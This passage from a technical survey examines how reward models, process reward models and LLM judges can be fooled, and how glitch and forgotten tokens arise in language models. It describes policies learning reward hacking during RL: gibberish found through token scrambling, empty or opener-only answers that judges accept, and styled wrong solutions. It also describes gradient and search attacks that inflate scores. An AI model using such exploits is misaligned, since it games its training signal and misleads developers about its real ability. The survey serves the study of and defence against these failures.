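In the experiments on improbable tokens, the rewards came from rules that checked answers. A reward model instead learns from examples, normally pairs of readable answers, and it can misjudge text unlike them, so its training doesn't determine how it scores a page of scrambled code. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

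The training program usually decodes the policy's response into text and encodes it again with the reward model's own tokenizer. When it does, the reward model doesn't receive the policy's original tokens, so the policy can exploit it only through unusual text, not through an unusual tokenization of ordinary text.

### Every token as an answer

A vocabulary is small enough that researchers can test every token in it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four of the models are based on Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

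All ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher scores, but the high-scoring tokens differed between models. Of two models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one ranked *LOVE* first and put *sonder*, an obscure word coined in 2012, in its top ten, while the Llama-based one ranked *freedom* first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of program code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in responses rejected as harmful.

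The researchers compared the reward models with people using about 7,500 things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between one reward model and another and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that two models ordered about 78% of pairs of items the same way on average, and a model agreed with the human ranking on about 65%.

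Reward models also tend to overvalue common words. In answers to the question about the greatest thing, more frequent English words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models. The effect remained in five models after Christian and colleagues accounted for how positive each word was. They think the preference comes from pretraining. This preference would make it harder for a policy to earn reward with rare words, but the frequency list covers ordinary English, so the result isn't evidence about odd fragments.

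Malformed tokens mostly scored low, but there were exceptions. For one Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, the twenty highest-scoring answers included three fragments of program code, and the end-of-text marker ranked second. Christian and colleagues do not analyse under-trained tokens as a group, but someone could compare their published scores with the results of Land and Bartolo's test for such tokens.

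An exhaustive search is impossible for longer answers, because just three tokens from Gemma's vocabulary allow about 17 quadrillion combinations. The researchers therefore used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to make chat models break their rules. It starts from a filler string, uses the reward model's gradient to propose token swaps, and keeps the swaps that help. On the smallest Gemma-based model, the best single token had scored 4.6. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4 and, for a slightly different question, a longer one that scored 9.7. The high-scoring answers were often ungrammatical and full of emoji or formatting marks, but they were still recognisably about love or life. Strings of code fragments scored as low as −17.

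### Training a policy to write gibberish

Zhang and colleagues did find meaningless text that scores well, by using RL for the search. Their method works as follows:

1. The attacking policy answers a prompt in ordinary language.
2. A fixed table replaces each token number with a number from the reward model's vocabulary.
3. The reward model's tokenizer decodes the new numbers, which usually produces gibberish.
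4. The reward model encodes and scores this text together with the original prompt.
5. GRPO updates the policy on the tokens it originally wrote, with the score as the only reward.

The tests used two kinds of token ID table. The first leaves the IDs unchanged but is used with a policy and a reward model that have different tokenizers, so the same ID stands for a different token in each. The second shuffles a vocabulary that both models share. This shuffle happens once, before training, and leaves special tokens in place.

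The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. A second target used Qwen3-8B as its base. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives average scores on 100 other prompts.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
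| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Trained policy, numbers unchanged | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

In the shuffled-vocabulary attack, the Llama-based model scored all 800 responses higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other three attacks, 92.9% to 97.9% of responses scored higher than GPT-5's.

Token sequences did not score well just for being unusual. No random sequence outscored GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model, and the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 before training, worse than random tokens. The table stayed fixed throughout, so the gain of about 62 points came entirely from optimization. High-scoring gibberish is evidently hard to find by chance, but a policy can find it using only the score.

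One published example of the attack with unchanged numbers repeats a reserved token, a placeholder that Llama's developers left unused. The repetition is probably a side effect of the table, which maps more than 23,000 Qwen token numbers, all those beyond the end of Llama's vocabulary, to this token because it is the last entry. A reserved token is likely to be under-trained, but Zhang and colleagues do not test whether it raises the score. Reserved tokens don't seem to be necessary, since their example from the shuffled vocabulary scored higher and consists mainly of programming identifiers, scraps of several languages and punctuation.

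The score also depended on the whole response. In the attack with unchanged numbers, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about +7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 scored more than +30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on length. However, the policy earned reward only for complete responses, so the last 256 tokens may contain something that matters more than length. Moving those tokens to the front of a shorter text would help separate the two explanations.

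### How far the gibberish result carries over

The experiment differs from ordinary RL in two ways that make gibberish easier to reach.

From the start of training, the fixed table turns each fluent sentence the policy writes into meaningless text, so every rollout tests a new piece of nonsense. Without the table, the policy would have to write the nonsense itself, one improbable token after another. If each of ten tokens had a probability of one in a thousand, the sequence would turn up about once in 10³⁰ rollouts. GRPO would almost certainly never sample the sequence and so could not reinforce it.

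Zhang and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty. To see what one might do, suppose that an ordinary policy found a response worth +43.78 and that the trainer subtracts β times the summed KL from the score. The response beats GPT-5's average by 26.3 points. Over 2,048 tokens, it would be worth writing only if its KL stayed below

26.3 / (2,048 β) nats per token

At β = 0.04 the limit is 0.32 nats, which gibberish would exceed unless it was repetitive enough for the reference model to predict. At β = 0.001 the limit is 12.8 nats, so every token the policy writes could have a probability of three in a million under the reference model. So a strong penalty would probably block this exploit, but a weak one would not. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its limits would differ.

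The result shows that such text exists and that scores alone can lead a policy to it, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary run.

### Token attacks on models that score steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) added up to 100 tokens to flawed solutions of AIME problems to try to raise the scores that three such models gave them.

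Tokens are discrete, so the researchers could not apply gradient ascent to them directly. Instead, they gave each added position a probability distribution over the vocabulary and adjusted these distributions by gradient ascent to raise the score. A growing entropy penalty then pushed each distribution toward a single token. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions and tested them on eight others. The table gives the best scores on the eight solutions used for optimisation.

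| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

The same 100 tokens also raised the smaller Skywork model's average score for the other eight solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's score barely changed, and the Qwen model's fell. The tokens that worked were mostly common connectives and formatting marks, so this attack didn't depend on rare vocabulary entries either.

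Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to how they combined the step scores. For the Skywork models they used the score of the last step, but for Qwen they used the lowest score of any step. To raise Qwen's overall score, added tokens must therefore raise the lowest step score without lowering another step's score below it. They also put the tokens before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork, which makes the models harder to compare.

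The failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness. On the Qwen model, the search ended with scores well below those of the same solutions with no added tokens, so a better optimiser might succeed. Each test used only eight solutions, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Judges are a simpler target. A judge is a language model that receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. Developers use judges where answers vary too much for a program to check.

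Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked responses as correct when they contained only the opening phrase of a solution. They discovered this when one of their RL runs collapsed and the policy wrote only such phrases. They then tested ten responses that contained no solution (a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers in four languages) on five sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of the time that judges accepted them. The last column is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

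| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

All of these responses are ordinary text. A colon is among the most common tokens in any vocabulary, and it is unusual here only because it is the whole answer.

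Zhao and colleagues propose a repaired judge called Master-RM. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 judgments and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples, so Master-RM's near-zero rates on them are not simply the result of memorisation. Master-RM agreed with human judgments about as well as GPT-4o did.

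Multi-sub RM is the right comparison for the repaired model because it has the same base model and was trained on the same 160,000 judgments, but without the extra examples. It accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning, so most of the average improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

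Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later tested Master-RM with many more strings. To find them, they let general-purpose models continue a cue for a solution, followed the most probable tokens for up to seven steps, and kept any string that turned a "No" into a "Yes". At least one of these strings fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the problem set. The rate was zero when they appended the strings to a real but wrong solution. They searched on other models, so a search on Master-RM itself might find strings that fool it more often.

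On general-purpose judges, at least one string worked on more than 90% of problems in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, partly because there were so many attempts. One set of strings had 936 entries, and the median success rate of a single string was 30.3%.

Li and colleagues also removed every string with special symbols, role markers or words that announce an answer. On Omni-Judge, a judge built on Llama 3, the success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Most of the strings that had worked on it contained chat-template markers, which an ordinary answer does not need. On Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because plain words worked almost as well.

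*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that empty characters and garbled text easily fooled all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, whether or not they had been fine-tuned for the task. Verifiers trained to give only a verdict were notably more robust. The lack of written reasoning cannot fully explain this robustness, because the judges that Li and colleagues fooled also gave their verdict in the first token.

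### What policies find without help

A policy can learn to produce gibberish even without a table that scrambles its tokens. Huang and colleagues rewarded a policy using a verifier they had fine-tuned, and the policy learned to fool it with either a single simple character or long, meaningless text. In the other studies, the policies exploited their reward models mostly with short, empty or fluent text.

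Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge, and gave the policy none of their attack strings. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, the researchers' threshold for a collapse. Across these runs and ten more on GSM8K, the judge wrongly accepted more than 13,000 responses, 88% of which were empty. A few hundred contained phrases from chat templates, so the policy did find some of the odd strings that the search had found.

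A policy that can solve the problems has less to gain from exploiting the judge, and a stronger policy did exploit it less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers, which is below the threshold.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with two of their process reward models. With the smaller Skywork model, the policy's score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but it wrote elaborate, wrong solutions and its accuracy never passed 4%. When the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from style.

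The token attack had failed on the Qwen model, but in RL the model's score reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy learned to write one harmless opening sentence and stop. Similarly, the judge General-Verifier accepted at least one of the transferred strings on fewer than 4% of problems, but when Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed. The judge invented answers for solutions that had stopped before reaching one. Resistance to a fixed list of strings, or to one kind of search, is therefore a poor guide to what happens in RL.

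Most of these policies found short or empty answers before gibberish, probably because such answers were more likely at the start of training. Most solutions already begin with an opening phrase, so the policy needs only one improbable token, the marker that ends the response. Once a group contains such a response, standard GRPO also amplifies it. GRPO divides by response length, so the end marker of an empty response gets as much weight as all the tokens of a 200-token solution combined, if both have the same advantage. Gibberish is easier to find if a verifier accepts many kinds of it, because the policy doesn't have to produce one particular sequence. This may have happened in Huang and colleagues' run.

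Nonsense can also appear in a response that earns its reward for another reason. In STAPO's experiments, the policies added stray words to correct answers, but these words did not affect the verifier's score. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, by contrast, rewarded the nonsense itself.

### KL penalties

None of these studies compares runs with and without a KL penalty, so its effect on such exploits can only be inferred from the formula. Because the penalty grows with the length of the unusual text, it is weakest against the short and empty answers that most of these policies produced.

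If the reference model ends its response immediately once in a million times, a policy that always does so has a KL of 13.8 nats. If the trainer subtracts the summed KL, scaled by β, from the reward, the penalty is 0.55 at β = 0.04 and 0.014 at β = 0.001. Each wrongly accepted answer receives a reward of 1, so if the judge always accepts the empty answer, the net reward is 0.45 even at the higher β. A policy that honestly solves 15% of problems, about the accuracy in the experiments of Li and colleagues, would get more reward by cheating. Long gibberish would incur a larger penalty because each additional improbable token adds to the KL.

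KL divergence is more useful as a warning sign. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, it surged as responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, so a developer monitoring either KL or response length would have noticed the collapse.

### Ensembles and filters

An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest using ensembles of process reward models because the ones they studied have different weaknesses, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

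The disagreements that Christian and colleagues measured suggest that comparing different models' scores would often reveal one model's errors. They also found that models with the same base model ranked tokens more similarly than their benchmark ranks alone would predict, so an ensemble should mix base models. Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish for both the Llama-based and the Qwen-based reward model, but they attacked each model separately, so it remains unclear whether the same text could score highly on both.

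Filters work against some exploits. Gradient searches tend to produce text with a perplexity of a million or more, which means that each token is about as hard for a language model to predict as a random pick from a million options. A perplexity filter could easily reject such text, but it would accept the strings that Li and colleagues found, which have a perplexity between 1 and 100, like ordinary writing. Empty responses are also easy to reject, but the policy may then exploit an opening phrase instead.

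Checking answers by rule first doesn't protect a judge from exploitation if the judge then reviews the rejected answers, because an empty answer always fails the rule and so reaches the judge. Huang and colleagues used this arrangement because rules alone missed about 14% of correct answers. With one judge that showed no sign of being exploited, it raised average accuracy after RL from 55.0% to 57.3%. They also found that fine-tuning could make a verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit during RL.

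Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. This cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

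### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds successful attacks, correctly labelled, to the reward model's training data. It has the best direct evidence of any of these defences, at least for judges. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples that included their strings, realistic wrong answers and correct answers. They then repeated the RL experiment with ten runs for each judge.

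| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| True accuracy during training, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The number of accepted empty answers across both question sets fell from 11,594 to 74. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the policy still degenerated into very short responses.

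When training a reward model to resist attack strings, the choice of strings matters more than their number. Training Omni-Judge on all 265 strings found with Llama models left the success rate of strings from other model families at 32%, about the same as before training. Nearly half of the 265 were variants of one chat-template trick. Giving nine kinds of string equal exposure lowered the rate to 10%, and a balanced choice of just ten strings lowered it to 4%. With fifty strings, 41 of which came from two kinds, the rate rose to almost 100%. Each selection was used in only one training run, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

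For reward models that output a score, Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on the gibberish their attack produced, but they have not tried it. Their policy produced different text with each table used to scramble the vocabulary, so a reward model trained on gibberish from one table might still fail on gibberish from another. Repeating the attack on the retrained model with a new table would test this.

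## Glitch tokens and forgotten tokens in released models

Some single vocabulary entries, called glitch tokens, cause trouble in released models far more easily than the gibberish that fooled reward models, which researchers had to search for. When a user asks a model to repeat a glitch token, the model answers with a different word or stops. A model can also have a forgotten token, a word it handles correctly in a prompt but can't write. Glitch tokens usually come from gaps in the pretraining text, while the best-documented case of a forgotten token comes from a gap in the fine-tuning data.

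### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer, into clusters of related meaning. They report in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that the token nearest the centre of a cluster was often unrelated to the rest of the cluster. The same few strings kept appearing there, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*.

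When asked to repeat *SolidGoldMagikarp*, ChatGPT wrote "distribute". It repeated *TheNitromeFan* as "182" and stalled on most of the other strings tested. An older GPT-3 model evaded the request, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They gave the few thousand tokens it failed to repeat to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were often pieces of familiar words, such as *bsite*, which ChatGPT completed to *website*. By 14 February, ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour.

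The position of a token's vector is an unreliable sign of a glitch token. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), the same researchers report that the odd tokens lay close to the centre of the vocabulary in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, but as far from it as possible in the largest GPT-2. They suggest that these vectors had barely moved from their starting values, which may differ between models.

Their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traces the strings to their origins. SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit user who was one of the most active members of a forum where people count upward, one number per post. Other strings came from the back end of an online shop, Minecraft logs and a Japanese mobile game, and ten came from a spaceflight game. Such text can be very common in a raw scrape of the web. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that OpenAI had built the tokenizer on scraped text like this and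 then trained the models on text that left much of it out.

### One tokenizer, different training text

Land and Bartolo's counts provide a test of that explanation because several models share a tokenizer but not training data. The table shows how many under-trained tokens they confirmed among just under 1,000 candidates per model.

| Tokenizer | Model | Model's data compared with the tokenizer's | Confirmed |
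|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Different | 178 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Closer | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Further away | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Further away | 200 |

OLMo has more than twelve times as many under-trained tokens as the two models whose training data match the tokenizer. The models also differ in other ways, but such a wide gap between models with nearly the same vocabulary is strong evidence that a mismatch between tokenizer and training data contributes to under-training. *SolidGoldMagikarp* was a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

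The tokenizer's training data for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, are public, so Land and Bartolo could find the files that certain tokens came from. Several long tokens came from a single document that illustrated how long a variable name can be in Java. *Ostschwizertütsch*, a word for a Swiss German dialect, came from one program's list of solutions to a word game. BPE counts every occurrence of a pair of symbols, including repeats within the same document, so one repetitive file can add a token to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to the count.

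### Finding them in the weights

Prompting a model with every token is slow, and a model can fail to repeat a string for other reasons. Land and Bartolo therefore look at the weights first. Pretraining pushes the output rows of all unused tokens in a similar direction, so their method searches for rows that point that way:

1. Take some tokens that are certainly unused, such as numbered placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, and average their output rows.
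2. Measure the angle between this average and every other row in the output matrix.
3. Prompt the model to repeat the 2% of tokens whose rows lie closest to the average.

If the model has a separate input matrix, the length of a token's input row works as well and needs no reference tokens. For OLMo, whose training data are public, these measures tracked token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo tested all the tokens, more than nine tenths of those that failed were in the top 2% of candidates.

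*To See the Unseen* (2026) found the same clustering in Gemma 3, which has 99 deliberately unused tokens in a vocabulary of 262,144. Their vectors were more alike than those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens, especially in the smaller models. The clustering may make such tokens harder to learn. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on symbolic reasoning, it reached 90% accuracy after about 500 steps with adjectives and letters as symbols, but needed about 5,000 with unused tokens.

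*GlitchMiner* (2024) looks for glitch tokens using the model's predictions instead. Glitch tokens tend to make next-token predictions more uncertain, so the method uses gradients to search the vocabulary for tokens that produce high entropy, then checks the tokens nearby.

### Counts in current models

The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite user reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models on three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. The table gives the percentage of the vocabulary that failed for six of the models.

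| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3 | 13.8 |

These shares are far above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo reported, but most of the difference probably comes from the studies' different definitions. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every one of several prompts designed to make repetition easy. Tang and colleagues count any answer that isn't an exact match, and they include fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

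Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, asked the chat version of the same model to repeat each token once. It failed on 4,743, but most of those can't be under-trained. The two Llama 3.1 models in the table share a vocabulary, and the larger one fails on 28% fewer tokens, so these tests partly measure how capable the model is.

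The smallest vocabulary in the table has the highest failure rate, so these counts don't show that larger vocabularies have proportionally more glitch tokens.

### Repairs

Tang and colleagues compared four published repairs, which act at different points. The table gives the average percentage of glitch tokens that each repair fixed across the models tested.

| Method | What it changes | Fixed, according to Fan and colleagues | Fixed, according to Tang and colleagues |
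|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity of selected neurons | 50.1 | 24.6 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's input vector | not tested | 58.4 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds small trained branches to later layers | 86.9 | 70.7 |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that the model receives | not tested | 85.1 |

Each group found its own method best. The two older methods that appear in both columns did much worse in the later tests. The stricter definition doesn't explain this, because GlitchCleaner fixed only 68.3% even when Tang and colleagues counted repetition alone. The groups did use different models.

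GlitchPatch uses the fact that most strings have many tokenizations. In one example, a model that receives *fortawesome* as a glitch token describes a game about building forts, although Fort Awesome makes icons. With a space between the words, it answers correctly. Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token removes that token but may break others that depend on the merge. In Qwen's tokenizer, removing *rastructure* also splits *Infrastructure* into three tokens. In both models tested this way, deleting the merges increased the number of glitch tokens.

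The method therefore doesn't change the tokenizer and replaces glitch tokens only after encoding. For each glitch token, it lists the sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, ranks them by a quick estimate of how often their tokens fail, and tests up to eight of them on the model. It stores the best sequence as a replacement if it also passes tests on a separate set of prompts. Normal tokens never change, so the repair can't damage text that contains no glitch token.

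The gains were smaller outside the three test tasks. When the researchers put glitch tokens into questions about named things, passages to copy and program code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The replacement table is specific to one set of weights, so a developer would have to rebuild it after any further training, including RL. Rebuilding takes between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

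GlitchPatch and GlitchCleaner both act only when a glitch token appears in the input, so neither would help a model that processes a token correctly as input but fails to generate it.

### A name that a model could not write

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, investigated its M2 models after users noticed that they seemed unable to write the name of the singer Ma Jiaqi (马嘉祺). The models could name his group and say when he debuted. But when asked who leads the group, they failed to produce his given name, 嘉祺, which is a single token in their vocabulary of 200,064.

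The company first suspected the tokenizer. If pretraining had split the name into 嘉 + 祺 and only the later stages had used the merged token, the merged token would be under-trained. Three checks ruled this out:

- The token's input vector had a normal length, unlike that of an untrained token.
- The vectors closest to it belonged mostly to other Chinese celebrities.
- The pretrained model completed a list of questions and answers about bands with the right name, while the post-trained model still avoided it.

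So the model had learned the token and then lost it. The post-training data contained fewer than five samples with 嘉祺.

MiniMax then compared the weights before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The input vectors had hardly changed, which explains why the model could still read the name. But the row for 嘉祺 in the output matrix was among the most changed in the vocabulary. Its neighbours had been mostly names before fine-tuning, but afterwards they included many markers for tool calls and file editing, and fragments of encoded data.

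This combination requires separate input and output matrices, because in a model that uses one matrix for both, the same drift would also change the token's input embedding.

The damage affected far more than one name. MiniMax compared each output row before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the row's direction is unchanged. A similarity of 0.95 means the row turned by about 18 degrees.

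| Language or script | Tokens | Below 0.95 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8,787 | 2,607 | 29.7 |
| Arabic | 6,082 | 265 | 4.4 |
| Chinese | 38,900 | 1,498 | 3.9 |
| Russian | 3,928 | 147 | 3.7 |
| English and other Latin script | 133,798 | 4,731 | 3.5 |
| Korean | 3,919 | 131 | 3.3 |
| Whole vocabulary | 200,064 | 9,805 | 4.9 |

Japanese makes up about 4% of the vocabulary but 27% of the tokens that drifted this far. Many of the worst affected were everyday phrases from Japanese blogs, which are common on the web but rare in the company's fine-tuning conversations. LaTeX commands, Wikipedia templates and Chinese advertising spam also drifted for the same reason.

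The finding also suggested an explanation for an older complaint that M2.5 sometimes mixed other languages into Japanese conversations. MiniMax suspected that the rows for Japanese tokens had drifted and become confused with those for other languages.

### Repair by repetition

To test the explanation, MiniMax repeated the fine-tuning with about 500 extra conversations. Each listed about 8,000 tokens in random order and asked the model to repeat them. Across these conversations, the model had to write every token in the vocabulary at least twenty times.

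| Test | Standard fine-tuning | With repetition data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity of any output row | 0.329 | 0.971 |
| Russian characters in answers about New Year's gift money in Japan | 47% | 1% |
| Russian characters in answers about a shrine on Mount Fuji | 5% | 1% |
| Hand-picked cases answered correctly | 4 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The model with the repetition data named Ma Jiaqi when asked who leads his group, and none of its output rows fell below 0.95. Each language test asked one question 100 times. The fall from 5% to 1% could be chance, but the fall from 47% to 1% is far too large for that. Because the test used only one question, the larger fall may still not be typical of Japanese conversations.

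The result for Korean is unclear because MiniMax's figures are inconsistent. Chinese characters appeared in 38% of the Korean short stories written by the model fine-tuned with the repetition data. For standard fine-tuning, MiniMax reports 49% in the table but 30% in the text, where it describes the two models as about equal. The repetition data therefore either lowered the rate by 11 points or raised it by 8. With 100 stories per model, neither difference would be clear evidence of an effect. MiniMax suspects that the fine-tuning data mixed Chinese and Korean, which would fit the small share of Korean tokens that drifted.

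Some of the hand-picked cases favour the repaired model because the task is to repeat a word three times, which is close to what it learned from the extra data. Fairer cases used questions whose answers called for particular Japanese words. On these, the standard model often wrote a near-synonym where the repaired model wrote the expected word.

The experiment shows that missing fine-tuning data caused the failures. It is weaker evidence that the output rows were responsible, because the extra conversations also trained the rest of the network. A more direct test would copy the pretrained output row for 嘉祺 into the faulty model and change nothing else.

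The standard model also wrote the name correctly when the prompt contained it ("Please introduce Ma Jiaqi"). So fine-tuning had made the token much less likely in some contexts, but not impossible.

Evidence from other models is weaker. *To See the Unseen* examined whether the vectors of rare tokens collapse during the instruction tuning of Gemma 3, but it could not confirm which tokens were rare in Google's tuning data. MiniMax had its own tuning data and could count how often each token appeared.

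MiniMax lists other remedies that it has not tested, such as mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning or removing useless tokens from the vocabulary and training further. It also argues that developers should consider the fine-tuning data when they choose the vocabulary. By that standard, a token for a spam phrase is a poor choice even if the model learns it well in pretraining, because fine-tuning won't maintain the model's ability to use it.

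### What RL would do to a token it never samples

Supervised fine-tuning caused the drift that MiniMax measured, but MiniMax's comparison ends before RL. The derivation below uses the formula for the score gradient to work out whether RL would also cause the drift or repair it. It assumes a separate output matrix and at first leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

At a position where token n is not the one written, the two kinds of training push its output row by

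−pₙ h in supervised training, and −A pₙ h in RL.

Here *h* is the network's internal state. If a token is missing from the supervised data, training only lowers its score in the current context, as in pretraining. In RL, a successful rollout lowers the score of every token it didn't use, and a failed rollout raises those scores.

In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were right, with advantages of about +1.73, and six were wrong, with advantages of about −0.58. Suppose all eight reach the same context, where the forgotten token has a probability of 0.001, and none of them samples it. The two right rollouts each lower the token's score by 0.00173, and the six wrong ones each raise it by 0.00058, so the changes sum to zero. Supervised training on the same eight texts would lower the score by 0.008 in total.

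The cancellation is exact only if the context and probability are the same in every rollout and all responses have equal weight. Otherwise, the remainder moves the token's row toward the contexts of failed rollouts and away from those of successful ones. If the token's probability is 0.001 in the failed rollouts but 0.0001 in the successful ones, its score rises by about 0.003. RL can therefore make an unsampled token slightly more likely, but only because other tokens led to failed rollouts, regardless of whether the token itself would have been right.

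Sampling the token once in a right answer would raise its score by about 1.73, more than 500 times as much. This happens in 0.8% of groups of eight if the probability is 0.001 per rollout, and in one group out of 125,000 if it is one in a million. If the question can't be answered without the token, every rollout in the other groups fails, so their advantages are all zero and the reward provides no gradient.

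RL on the model's own rollouts therefore can't directly restore a token that the policy never samples. The policy might instead write the name as two tokens, 嘉 + 祺. A verifier that checks the decoded text would accept this, and RL would then reinforce the two-token spelling while the single token stayed forgotten. Retokenization drift would help here, because a trainer that re-encoded the text would get the single token 嘉祺 and raise its probability, even though the policy had not sampled it.

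A KL penalty would probably hinder recovery. The reference model usually assigns the forgotten token a very low probability too, so the penalty discourages any large increase in that probability.

The optimiser could widen the gap between supervised training and RL. Since Adam adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, even very small gradients can move a row far if they keep the same direction. This may be how the row for 嘉祺 drifted so far despite the factor pₙ, although MiniMax doesn't name its optimiser. Under RL the gradients change sign and should partly cancel, which is a reason to expect less drift per update, but not zero drift. The internal states *h* also change during RL, which can alter a token's score even if its row doesn't change.

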